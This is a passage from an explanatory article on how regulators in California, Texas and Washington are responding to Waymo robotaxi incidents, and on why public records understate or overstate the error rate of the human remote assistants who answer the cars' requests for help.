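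In its filing, San Francisco's SFMTA proposes that the state go further and require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about the plans and test them in joint exercises. Companies would also have to give local authorities, on request, the number, duration and location of stops. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements.

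The city has the stronger case on planning. Waymo's improvements address the emergency that has just happened, and while the details are secret, only the company can judge whether they are sufficient. A joint exercise would at least test whether someone answers the phone. The California freeway ban stays until Waymo convinces the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has corrected the problem.

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations require licences and emergency response plans, and strengthen oversight of driverless fleets. The state can withdraw a licence if a company's cars repeatedly block emergency crews. Neither a licence nor a response plan in itself sets a standard for how accurately remote assistants answer the cars' requests for help.

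Congress has mostly asked questions about remote assistance, though Markey plans legislation that would regulate it directly. School Bus Fleet connects the Senate inquiry with the false answer in Austin. NHTSA can already influence remote assistance through recalls, as it did when Waymo included more remote help in its June remedy. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations after its Austin investigation, but it cannot make companies follow them.

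Most of these measures are meant to make it faster to reach a company when one of its cars is in the way, so they could prevent another 53-minute call. They would not have prevented the assistant's "No" in Austin. That would have required a rule on how companies test assistants' answers, or on which questions can be settled by a single reply.

### What the records leave out

The false answer in Austin became public partly because the school bus had stop-arm cameras, which record drivers who pass illegally. The school district also reported several similar incidents, and the NTSB was already paying attention. A row of cones has no camera, so if an assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and the car drives through without hitting anything, there may be no record outside the company.

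Federal crash reports do not fill this gap, because a wrong answer can be dangerous without causing a crash that companies have to report. NHTSA received Waymo's required report on the Santa Monica collision within five days, but the car that passed the school bus hit nobody.

Correct answers are even less visible. An assistant who recognises a closed lane and keeps a car out of it may prevent a serious crash, but nobody investigates a crash that was avoided. The known incidents therefore leave out the successes of remote help, which makes it look worse than it is, as well as mistakes that no outsider noticed, which makes it look better.

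Companies keep the number of requests secret, so outsiders can't calculate how often assistants make mistakes. One mistake in 100 questions about school buses that winter would be an error rate of 1%, while one in 10,000 would be 0.01%. The public record is consistent with both rates, and also with 50 mistakes in 10,000 questions if 49 of them went unreported.

Waymo is in a position to know much more. It logs what its cars do, and it withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake, so it must have some way of finding mistakes.
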